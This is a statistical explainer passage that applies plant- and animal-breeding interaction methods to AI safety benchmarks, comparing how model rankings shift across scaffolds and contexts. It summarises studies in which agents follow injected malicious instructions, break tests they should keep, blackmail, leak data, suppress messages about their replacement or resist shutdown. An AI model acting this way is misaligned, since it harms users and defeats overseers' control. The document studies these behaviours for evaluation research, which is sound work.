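The average rises from 20% to 40% in both versions, and the two-way analysis gives an interaction variance of 50 in both. An equation by the geneticist Alan Robertson, which *Identifying candidate genes affecting developmental time in Drosophila melanogaster* applies to fruit flies at two temperatures, shows where the 50 comes from:

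V(interaction) = ½(σ₁ − σ₂)² + σ₁σ₂(1 − r)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the models' rates in the two contexts, and r is the correlation between the two sets of rates. With the wider spread, σ₁ is 10, σ₂ is 20 and r is 1, so the interaction is ½ × 10² + 0 = 50. With the new order, both standard deviations are 10 and r is 0.5, so the interaction is 0 + 100 × 0.5 = 50.

The model component, which equals rσ₁σ₂ when there are two contexts, is 200 with the wider spread and only 50 with the new order. But even the new order would not affect a buyer who only wants the safest model, because B and C change places while A is the safest in both contexts.

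A change of scale can shrink the first kind of interaction. When the rates are converted to log-odds, the interaction in the wider-spread version falls from 25% of the model component to about 4%. No such conversion can restore the old order of B and C, because a higher rate always has higher odds.

### What the correlation does and does not show

In Alt's robotics benchmark, the six models' scores in the chat about an imagined robot correlate with their scores in the simulator at r = 0.45. The interaction variance between these two settings is 714, of which 337 comes from the wider spread of scores in the simulator and 377 from the imperfect correlation. Much of the disagreement between the settings is due to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without which r would be 0.70.

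The correlation between two contexts can be imperfect even when the models keep the same order. Alt's six models have the same order in the text log and the simulator, with DeepSeek and Kimi K3 tied in both, but r is 0.92 and the correlation term contributes 90 of the interaction variance of 187. The gaps between models changed unevenly, since DeepSeek and Kimi K3 each rose by 32 points and Qwen3.8-27B, which was already at 83%, rose by only 7.

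The same pair of settings shows that models can respond in opposite directions without changing order. The three open-weight models became more dangerous in the simulator, while Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 28% to 23% and GPT-6.1 Sol from 10% to 1%. Models can also change order while moving in the same direction. When the task changes from answering in chat as the robot to writing a whole plan, DeepSeek rises from 1% to 49% and Claude from 11% to 31%, which puts DeepSeek above Claude. The direction of change is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new setting makes models safer, while the order is useful to a buyer choosing between models.

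*Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis* (Waters, van der Werf and colleagues, 2023) treats any correlation (r) below 1 between environments as a sign of re-ranking. That is reasonable for the 652 barley genotypes it analyzes. If genotype effects follow a bell curve, two genotypes picked at random change places with probability arccos(r)/π, which is zero only when r is 1. One pair in three changes places at r = 0.5, and about one in five at r = 0.8. Six models form only fifteen pairs, so it is easier to look at them directly.

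### Choosing in one context for use in another

The idea of a correlation between environments goes back to Falconer's *The Problem of Environment and Selection* (1952). He treated performance in two environments as two different traits that are genetically correlated, much like height and weight. He wanted to know whether a breeder should select in the environment where the improved breed will live or in one that brings out the desired trait more clearly.

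Falconer's answer compares the progress from selecting in a test environment with the progress from selecting directly in the target environment. If selection is equally strict in both, the ratio is

r × √(heritability in the test environment / heritability in the target environment).

For AI models, the reliability of the measured rates can take the place of heritability. Suppose that unsafe actions are so rare in ordinary use that a practical number of runs gives a reliability of only 0.36, while a high-pressure test gives 0.81. The ratio is then 1.5r, so the high-pressure test is the better basis for choosing a model if r is above 0.67. Falconer thought that indirect selection would seldom be better than direct selection. It may be better more often for AI models, because rare failures are hard to measure, but evaluators still have to measure r.

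In 1959, Robertson divided the interaction between two sources, unequal variances and imperfect correlations. Ding, Tier and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-environment trial analysis for Pinus radiata*, credit him with the first such partition, and they found both sources in the trunk diameters of pines at five Australian sites. Robertson also suggested 0.80 as the correlation below which an interaction becomes biologically important. *The superiority of multi-trait models with genotype-by-environment interactions* applies this threshold to pigs in Beijing and Fujian. The correlations for four traits ranged from 0.62 to 0.72, but with standard errors of 0.13 to 0.16, none is clearly below 0.80.

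The uncertainty is much larger with only a few models. If Alt's six models were a random sample, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.45 would run from about −0.57 to 0.92.

Noise lowers the observed correlation and inflates the observed spreads. It also varies between contexts. With 50 runs, the noise variance of a rate is about 4 squared percentage points when the true rate is 2%, and 50 when the true rate is 50%. An evaluator should therefore subtract each context's own noise variance. In *Genomic analysis of the slope of the reaction norm for body weight*, the genetic variance of body weight in Australian sheep appeared to rise by about 177% along a range of growth environments when noise was assumed equal everywhere. The rise was much smaller when noise was allowed to vary.

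Yamada (1962), in *Genotype by Environment Interaction and Genetic Correlation of the same Trait*, showed how to express the correlation in terms of the variance components of a two-way analysis. The simplest such ratio, V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)], is correct only if the spreads are equal. For the new-order version of the invented table it gives 50/100 = 0.5, which is correct. For the wider-spread version it gives 200/250 = 0.80, although the true correlation is 1, so a researcher who relied on it would wrongly suspect a change of order.

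With more than two contexts, each pair has its own correlation, and an average can hide large differences between pairs. In *Towards a sweetpotato genomic-enabled breeding*, the genetic correlations of root yield between environments range from −0.04 to 0.99. Some of those trials practically duplicated each other, while others gave almost no information about each other.

### Finlay–Wilkinson regression

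Fifteen correlations for six contexts are hard to take in, so breeders often look for a simpler pattern. Finlay and Wilkinson (1963), in *The analysis of adaptation in a plant-breeding programme*, grew 277 barley varieties for several seasons at three sites in South Australia. They graded each site and season by the average yield of all the varieties, then fitted a line to each variety's yield against that average, on a logarithmic scale. A variety with a slope of 1 responds like the average variety. One with a slope of 2 responds twice as strongly, and one with a slope of 0 yields the same everywhere. The varieties with the highest average yields all had slopes close to 0.8.

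For AI models, the input would be a table of unsafe-action rates with one row per model and one column per context. The average rate in each column measures how dangerous the context is. In Alt's table, the slopes are 2.3 for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Kimi, 1.5 for Qwen, 0.3 for Claude and about 0 for the two GPT models. The lines fit well, accounting for 85% of the interaction sum of squares. *The statistical analysis of multi-environment data* (Malosetti, Ribaut and van Eeuwijk, 2013) reports a much worse fit for 211 maize families in eight environments, where the lines accounted for 28% of the variation that the additive model left unexplained, which also included experimental error.

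But the good fit is partly due to the small number of models. Each of the six models makes up a sixth of the average it is regressed on, so the regression partly compares each model with itself. Excluding DeepSeek from the average raises DeepSeek's slope from 2.3 to 3.1. With only two models, if one has the same rate in every context and the other varies, the method always gives slopes of exactly 0 and 2 and a perfect fit.

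How the contexts rank also depends on which models are tested. The simulator is the most dangerous of Alt's settings when rates are averaged across all six models (46%), but the second safest across the three closed models (8%). Finlay and Wilkinson could reasonably assume that a season was bad if 277 varieties did badly in it, but three or six models are too few to support a similar claim about an AI system's context.

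We also can't tell from a steep slope whether a model changes rank, since the slope mixes both kinds of interaction. Waters and colleagues separate them with another idea of Falconer's. If the models with high average rates also have steep slopes, the lines fan out and mostly keep their order. The squared correlation between averages and slopes is therefore the share of the variation in slopes that comes from changes in spread. In the barley data, removing this share raised the agreement with an independent measure of stability from about 0.25 to over 0.80. For Alt's six models, the squared correlation is 0.55, so slightly more than half of the variation in slopes comes from changes in spread. With so few models, though, the 95% interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

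### AMMI

Contexts may be dangerous in more than one way. One model might fail when it controls a robot and another when a user applies pressure, and no single ranking of contexts would capture both. The additive main effects and multiplicative interaction (AMMI) method allows for this. It first removes the model effects and context effects from the same table of rates. It then gives each model and each context a score so that the products of these scores match the interactions across the table as closely as possible. These scores form the first axis. The method repeats this step on what remains to get a second axis, and so on.

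A positive product means that the model is more dangerous in that context than the additive effects predict. In the maize trials, two axes explained 51% of the variation left over by the additive model, compared with 28% for the regression lines. In Alt's table, the first axis explains 92% of the interaction. Its context scores separate the simulator from the two chat settings, and its model scores separate the three open-weight models from the three closed ones. AMMI used no information about which models were open.

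The 92% is weaker evidence of a pattern than it may appear, because AMMI fits the first axis to explain as much of the interaction as possible. In a table of six models and six contexts, pure noise would typically put about half of the interaction on that axis. In smaller tables, two axes can fit perfectly even when there is no pattern. *Dissecting genotype-by-environment interactions and genetic diversity in gamma irradiation-derived bread wheat* covers 24 wheat varieties in three environments, where the interaction has 46 degrees of freedom. The first axis uses 24 of them and the second uses the other 22, so two axes reproduce the whole interaction whatever the data look like. The same is true of three models in any number of contexts. An evaluator with three models can still draw the plot, but its fit is not evidence of a pattern.

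More models would help with all this, but adding them also changes the interaction being measured. Saltz and colleagues note that a study with more genotypes is more likely to include one with an unusual reaction norm, and so tends to produce a higher estimate of the interaction.

### Rank correlations and near-ties

If only the order matters, it seems natural to compare ranks instead of rates. Spearman's correlation does this for two contexts. With *n* models and no ties, it is

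ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the new-order version of the invented table, A stays first and B and C swap, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5.

Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, extends the comparison to any number of contexts. The calculation adds up each model's ranks over *m* contexts and measures how much the totals differ:

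W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared deviations of the totals from their average. W is 1 if every context gives the same order. In the example, the totals are 2, 5 and 5, so S is 6 and W is 0.75. This sounds better than a Spearman correlation of 0.5, but both describe the same two rankings. Unrelated rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, so with two contexts a W of 0.5 means no agreement beyond chance. And with only three models, there are just six possible orders, so two unrelated contexts will agree perfectly one time in six.

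Over Alt's six settings, W is 0.78 after a correction for ties. W is high because Qwen is last everywhere and the two GPT models stay near the top. DeepSeek's rank varies more, which a reader who saw only W would probably miss. It is second safest in one chat setting, safest in the other, and tied for fourth in the simulator.

Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. If three models have rates of 10%, 11% and 12% in one context and 12%, 11% and 10% in another, ρ is −1, the lowest possible value, although no model moved by more than two points. With 50 runs per cell, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 6 points, so chance alone could easily have produced the reversal. Even a real reversal this small would matter to few buyers. Ranking turns even a tiny difference between two models into a full rank, and a panel of similar models has many near-ties.

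### Testing whether two models really change places

In 1985, Gail and Simon developed a test for whether the better of two treatments in a clinical trial differs between groups of patients. Medical statisticians call such a reversal a qualitative interaction. For AI, two models take the place of the treatments, and contexts take the place of the patient groups. SAS's manual *The FREQ Procedure* lists the test's inputs as the difference in rates and its standard error for each group.

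The test divides each difference by its standard error and squares the result. It adds these squares separately for the contexts where the first model is worse and the contexts where the second is worse, and the smaller sum is the test statistic, so a high value requires good evidence in both directions. With two contexts and the usual 5% threshold, the two differences must have opposite signs and each be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero.

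B and C in the invented table would not pass the test. With 50 runs per cell, the 10-point differences are about 1.2 and 1.0 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.16. With the same rates, the result would be significant at about 133 runs per cell.

For DeepSeek and Claude in Alt's six settings, the sums are about 38 and 123, and the p-value for the smaller one is far below one in a million. But this calculation treats the 110 episodes in each cell as independent, when they come from only eleven tasks. If all ten episodes of a task always ended the same way, the effective sample size would be eleven, the smaller sum would fall to 3.8 and the p-value would rise to about 0.23. The correct p-value is somewhere between these two, and more tasks would settle it better than more episodes.

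Evaluators can also run the test with two contexts as the treatments and the models as the groups. It then checks whether moving from one context to the other makes some models safer and others more dangerous, rather than whether the models change order.

This test needs only two models, so it can be used on panels too small for regression or AMMI, but its result applies only to the two models compared. Six models make fifteen pairs, and testing all of them at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive. The test can also fail when rates are very low, because two models with no unsafe actions in a context have an estimated standard error of zero, which leaves the ratio undefined.

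A significant interaction does not always mean that the order reverses. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) show this in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* with a trial of about 1,000 patients who had brain surgery for a ruptured aneurysm. Among men, 69% of those whose bodies were cooled had a good outcome, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The general test for interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test for a reversal was not (p above 0.2). Under Bayman and colleagues' Bayesian method, the probability of a true reversal rose from 16% before the data to 64% after, so a reversal remained uncertain.

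They then asked whether the reversal would be large enough to matter, counting only differences of at least 10 percentage points. The probability that cooling meaningfully helped one sex and meaningfully harmed the other was practically zero. AI evaluators could likewise set a minimum before looking at the results. With a 10-point minimum, the two GPT models in Alt's benchmark never change places by enough to count, while DeepSeek and Claude do. That minimum would be much too high for a catastrophic action, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% could decide which model to use. Showing that two models change places at such low rates would take thousands of runs per cell.

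## Crossed benchmark experiments with models and scaffolds

Alt's robotics benchmark has only eleven tasks, so its evidence that two models really swap ranks is uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard, has 2,617 test questions. Gringras preregistered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. He ran six models in four ways and, after exclusions, scored 60,112 responses. He used the February 2026 versions of Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which are older than today's leading models.

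The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, so the unbiased reply is "unknown". TruthfulQA (817) tests whether models give truthful answers. A mix of XSTest and OR-Bench (500) tests whether models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The last 500 questions measure sycophancy, defined here as the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed.

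### Four ways of running a model

In a direct call, the model receives the question and answers once. In ReAct, it alternates between written reasoning and tool use for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and the models used any of them in only about a quarter of runs. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

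Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of responses to direct calls were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

Much of the loss under map-reduce is related to the multiple-choice format, which three of the four benchmarks use. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, which usually leaves out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, of which 75 started from a question with options. In those 75, the options never reached the first worker, and they reached the second in three runs and the third in five. The final call receives the original question, but also the workers' answers to sub-questions that usually lacked the options.

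As a check, he put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. This reduced the average loss over five models from 17.3 points to 7.0 and also shrank the interaction. Losses ranged from 7.5 points for Llama to 30.5 for DeepSeek without the options, and from 1.5 for Opus to 10.5 for DeepSeek with them. So a good part of the apparent difference in how well models withstand delegation came from how they handled the missing answer options.

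### The variance table

| Source | Share of variance in single responses |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

These are eta-squared values. They add up to slightly less than 100% because the cells differ in size and one combination is missing.

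The residual is large because, as in the worked example, single yes-or-no outcomes are mostly unpredictable. Responses in a cell with a safe rate of 75% have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.188, compared with about 0.194 for all responses together. The residual also contains the three-way interaction of model, scaffold and benchmark, but this accounts for only about 0.8 of the 77.6 points.

At least some of this yes-or-no variation is systematic. Each model answered each question once per scaffold, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, and some questions are harder than others. Gringras compared direct and scaffolded answers to the same questions, leaving out sycophancy but adding a control set on factual recall. The two answers received different verdicts in 14.8% of pairs. If every verdict were an independent draw from its cell's rate, about a quarter of the pairs would have differed.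 Repeated runs of each question would show how much of the residual is stable.

The benchmark share is not a pure context effect either, because it also depends on how hard the questions are and how they are scored. With direct calls, the safe rate was 90.8% on BBQ, 83.5% on TruthfulQA, 74.5% on XSTest and OR-Bench, and 33.8% on sycophancy. Sycophancy alone accounts for about four fifths of the benchmark sum of squares. Its low rate may mean that models give in to users easily, or that these questions are harder or scored more strictly. Models did about 20 points better on a sample of the same questions in open-ended form. Replacing BBQ with a harder bias test would change the 15.1% benchmark share even if every model behaved the same. Comparisons between scaffolds are cleaner because the questions and scoring stay the same.

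The scaffold share is only 0.5%, but it averages over large effects in opposite directions. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate on TruthfulQA by 19 points and raised it on XSTest and OR-Bench by about 8. It changed average sycophancy by only 0.4 points, but raised it by 16.8 points in Opus 4.6 and lowered it by 18.8 in Llama 4. DeepSeek's safe rate on TruthfulQA was 47.5 points higher with its best scaffold (multi-agent) than with its worst (map-reduce).

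Such differences have little effect on the figures in the table because each cell holds so few responses. A TruthfulQA cell contains about 1.4% of the total, so even a 30-point departure from the expected rate in one cell adds only about 0.6% to the total variance. A small share therefore doesn't rule out a change that would matter a great deal to someone who uses that model with that scaffold.

Gringras tentatively explains why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions. The sycophancy questions describe the user, and when the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer agreed with the user more often. Opus's sub-questions repeated these details for 50% of items and Llama's for 26%. But he looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and it doesn't establish that the repetition caused the agreement.

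### Whether the models change order

The ranking clearly changes in the sycophancy results, which are reported as the percentage of answers in which the model did not give in to the user. Gemini is missing because the provider served an older Gemini model for these questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
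| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

The models rank in the same order in the first three columns. Under map-reduce, Opus drops from first to third. It leads GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points (2.1 standard errors) with direct calls and trails it by 13.6 points (4.4 standard errors) under map-reduce. Both differences exceed the 1.645 standard errors that the Gail–Simon test requires. This evidence is better than that from Alt's benchmark because the roughly 500 responses in each cell come from different questions.

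Averaged over all four benchmarks, Opus has the highest safe rate of the five models under every scaffold, but its lead shrinks from 11.8 points with direct calls to 1.8 under map-reduce. The other four change order with every scaffold. Llama rises from last to second under map-reduce, and DeepSeek falls from fourth to last, 11 points behind the next model. A two-way analysis of these 20 averages gives variance components of 49% for models, 27% for scaffolds and 24% for the interaction. The corresponding components were 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.5% when the same data were analyzed as single responses.

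Some models are much more sensitive to scaffolds than others. For each model, Gringras measured the gap between the best and worst scaffold on each benchmark, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 27.7 points for DeepSeek, 17.3 for Mistral, 16.2 for Opus, 14.0 for GPT-5.2, 13.6 for Llama and 6.1 for Gemini, whose average covers only three benchmarks. Yet scaffolds explain just 0.1% of the variance in Llama's responses, because its gains on some benchmarks offset its losses on others.

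### The reliability of an overall ranking

The generalizability coefficient of 0.251 estimates how well an overall safety ranking would hold up with other scaffolds and other benchmarks. With four of each, the formula is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(model × scaffold)/4 + V(remainder)/16].

Gringras computed it from 80 safe rates, one for each combination of model, benchmark and scaffold, using the five models with complete data. The benchmark main effect drops out, as the context effect did in the earlier formula. Averaging hundreds of responses into each rate also removes most of the yes-or-no variation. Together these two sources made up more than 90% of the variance in the table. The model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for 58.8% of what remains, although it was only 1.9% of the variance in single responses. The model component corresponds to a standard deviation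 of only 2.6 points between models.

The 95% interval, from 0.000 to 0.879, is wide mainly because there are only five models. The estimate also depends on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 with Gemini included, and it was zero before Gringras excluded the faulty records. He concludes that decisions about whether to deploy a model should not rest on a single overall safety score, though these results don't prove that an overall ranking is worthless.

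Gringras discusses a conflict of interest in the study. He built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so the prompt formats and rules for extracting answers may suit Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Without Opus, the average loss under map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant. Opus also had the largest overall loss under map-reduce, which is hard to explain by favoritism alone. Gringras wants an independent team to repeat the work with software built with another model.

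He also scored answers as unsafe when the software could not read them, and these made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce. Leaving them out reduces Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. The scaffolds were simple and had no web search or other outside information, so commercial agents may respond differently. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not deception or help with weapons.

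### Crossed experiments with working agents

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scaffolds that people use in practice to run agents. (Many papers call a scaffold a "harness".) Agents were given 128 tasks in which a file, message, plug-in or similar item contained a malicious instruction, and each task was run three times. Four models ran under all three scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

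| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 |

The variance components are 60% for models, 16% for scaffolds and 24% for the interaction. Very little of the interaction is noise, because each cell has 384 runs. Kimi K2.6 is the most vulnerable model under every scaffold, but the order of GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 depends on the scaffold. GLM's rate is 23.5 points higher than MiniMax's with OpenClaw and 14.2 points lower with Nanobot. This reversal is significant in the Gail–Simon test even if the three runs of each task are counted as one. Bai and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only with OpenClaw, so those results can't be used to estimate the interaction.

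Other safety experiments found a more stable ranking of models. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed coding agents in software projects where a careless command could delete data or leak secrets, and repeated 100 of the tasks under three scaffolds. The rank correlations between scaffolds were 0.83 to 0.89, so roughly one pair of models in six could still change places. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest and GPT-5.4 the second safest under all three. Models and scaffolds still interacted considerably. Under one scaffold, 60.7% of GPT-5.4's runs were harmful, compared with 39.2% under another, while MiniMax-M2.5 stayed at about 67%.

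The order may have been steadier because the three scaffolds were fairly similar loops in the same sandbox. OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes differ in how they handle tools, memory and permissions. But finished products don't always differ much. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents in Claude Code and Codex took unsafe actions at rates within 3 points of those in OpenClaw when all had the same extra instructions.

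How much the scaffold matters can depend on the model. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that weaker models caused harm under most scaffolds, whereas stronger ones often caused harm on a task under one scaffold but not another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it was supposed to keep intact in 26% of task sequences under a simple scaffold and in 36% to 62% under three others. One of those three made little difference for Claude Opus 5.5, which broke tests in 15 of 58 sequences under the simple scaffold and 17 of 58 under the other. *BOBA* describes GLM's result as a property of the model, but in a two-way analysis it would mostly count as interaction, because the other models did not respond to the change of scaffold in the same way.

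An experiment that varies one factor at a time would miss an interaction between model and scaffold. *ActBench* (2026) compared models under one scaffold and then six scaffolds with one model. Attacks on that model succeeded in at least 73.7% of malicious runs under every scaffold. A more robust model might have benefited much more from a good scaffold, but *ActBench* did not test those combinations. *HarnessSafe* (2026) has the same gap because it compared seven agent configurations and then varied the model only in Claude Code.

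### Why estimates of the scaffold's importance disagree

Studies of ability, mostly in coding, seem to disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models, and that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. The first study used three models that scored within 5 points of each other under every scaffold, so the variance between models had to be small and their order could easily reverse. The second used eight models with a wider spread of ability.

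One unusual scaffold can have a similar influence. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents asked for clarification when a task left out something important. The standard deviation was 7.4 points between four scaffolds and 3.9 between models. But one scaffold, NullClaw, accounted for 98.9% of the scaffold variance. Without it, the standard deviation was 0.9 points between scaffolds and 2.7 between models, so models varied more than scaffolds.

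Adding or removing a model can also change the interaction estimated for the others. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crossed ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points higher with the Goose scaffold than the additive effects predicted, but only 1.9 points higher when Qwen3.8 was excluded from the analysis.

Public leaderboards cover more models but lack results for many model-scaffold pairs. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analyzed 166 runs of coding agents and attributed 53% of the variance in ability to models, 38% to scaffolds and 9% to particular pairs. However, 93 models appeared with only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds with only one model, which made it hard to separate model effects from scaffold effects. Among models and scaffolds that each appeared in at least two combinations, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. The order of two models reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons,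 both with small gaps.

That 5% is well below the 24% interaction in both *HarnessRisk* and the averages from *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The particular combination of model and scaffold may matter more for safety than for coding ability, but three studies with different models and scales are weak evidence for this.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the reliability of rankings on nine agent benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone. The two differ because a model's particular fit with a scaffold is useful information for someone buying the complete system, but error for someone comparing models for use elsewhere.

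Some estimates disagree only because they count the interaction differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines its "harness share" as the scaffold effect plus the interaction. For the four models in *HarnessRisk*, this definition would raise the scaffold's share of the sum of squares from 19% to 34%. De Villemereuil and Chevin's convention would instead add the interaction to the model effect, raising the models' share from 66% to 81%.

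Any of these figures can be misleading if each combination is run too few times. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of complete scaffolds ran each combination only once or twice, so part of the apparent scaffold effect may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models under four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The largest difference between scaffolds for any one model was 26.7 points, or four tasks. Rerunning a single combination with identical settings changed its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, a change half as large.

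## Experiments that vary features of the environment independently

Two scaffolds usually differ in several ways, so a crossed experiment can show that behavior changed without showing which difference caused it. To find the cause, researchers change single features of a scenario and keep the rest fixed. An influential early example is *Agentic misalignment* (2025) by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, which placed models in fictional companies, where some of them resorted to blackmail or leaked information. A threat to replace the model, or a conflict between its goal and the company's, made such actions more common. But Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a detail unrelated to any incentive, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name, affected the amount of blackmail more than removing the explicit goal conflict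 did.

A few scenarios cannot show whether such effects are general. *Propensity Inference*, published in April 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested them much more widely.

### Twelve factors varied at random

Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 models from four companies in 11 environments based on six scenarios. The newest models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are well behind today's leading ones. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, meaning an action of its own that violates norms or human intentions. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

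Six of the twelve factors are "strategic", because they affect whether the unsanctioned action would serve a goal:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the humans want
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the action would work
- whether its reasoning is private

The other six are instructions against misaligned behavior, instructions about acting independently, instructions on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the tag that marks the model's reasoning.

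These factors have about 7.4 million possible combinations, far too many for a fully crossed design. So the researchers chose each factor's value independently at random in each of 628,653 runs. Runs with and without a goal conflict therefore have roughly the same mix of dates, threats and instructions, and any systematic difference between them comes from the conflict.

The statistical model is a logistic regression:

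P(unsanctioned action) = σ(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

The intercept b sets the starting log-odds, and each c is the amount that a factor's current value adds to them. When one analysis covers several models and environments, every model–environment pair gets its own intercept. That intercept absorbs whatever is constant for the pair, including the model effect, the effect of the environment as a whole and their interaction. A model that misbehaves in 80% of runs and one that misbehaves in 2% can therefore have the same c values. The results describe how models respond to changes within an environment and do not include a model share.

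The published counts give 253 rates of unsafe behavior, one for each model in each environment. A two-way analysis of these rates attributes 9% of the variance to models, 30% to environments and 61% to their interaction. Noise is negligible because most rates are based on more than 1,000 runs. In one email-assistant environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 92% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 5%. In another environment, where the model should flag an incorrect automated decision, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 17% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 94%.

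Some of this interaction reflects ability rather than propensity. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that in two environments, including the one with the incorrect decision, some models may have misunderstood the task. Excluding those two triples the model share to 27%, with 22% for environments and 51% for the interaction, which remains the largest component.

### What changed behavior

The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each group, and both together, improved the fit of the regression over the intercepts alone. If the improvement is A with the strategic factors, B with the others and C with all twelve, the strategic share is (A − B + C)/(2C). With invented values of 60, 50 and 100, it would be 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, so the two groups explained about the same amount. This is a share of what the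 factors explain, not of all variation in behavior. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary for general readers, notes that a different choice of factors might have given a different split.

A stated goal and a goal conflict each typically multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behavior by about 1.5. Among the model–environment pairs where one of these factors had a statistically significant effect, 92% showed the expected increase. This figure excludes pairs with no clear effect, so it is not the share of all pairs in which goals mattered.

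More capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflict, but this result depends heavily on one environment. In that environment, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as acting against instructions. Without a goal conflict, the Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email. With one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the behavior could have an innocent explanation, the effects of goals shrank considerably for the more capable half of the models.

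Filler content, such as extra emails or false security alerts, affected models differently depending on the developer. It increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. This is a model-by-context interaction at the level of model families. Averaging over all the models would obscure it because the increases and decreases partly cancel.

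All three Meta models are in the least capable quarter of the panel, which probably helps explain why filler's influence at first seemed to change with capability. But the 23 models come from only four companies, and models from the same company share data and training methods, so the study has far fewer than 23 independent cases. We can't tell which part of Anthropic's or Meta's training produced the difference.

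A fuller statistical model would give each language model its own average sensitivity to each factor and let that sensitivity vary between environments. Järviniemi and colleagues considered this approach, but it would have needed many more environments. It would estimate how much models differ in their responses, which is close to de Villemereuil and Chevin's genetic variance in plasticity. The researchers did test for interactions between the factors, such as whether the action's chance of success mattered more when the model had a goal. They found no significant interactions, but the test was exploratory and covered few combinations.

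### Why study changes instead of rates

The researchers compare odds to learn why a behavior occurs, because its overall rate often fits several explanations. A model that interferes with its own shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may exploit a weakness that would let researchers talk the model into almost anything. If removing only the threat of shutdown reduces the interference, self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation.

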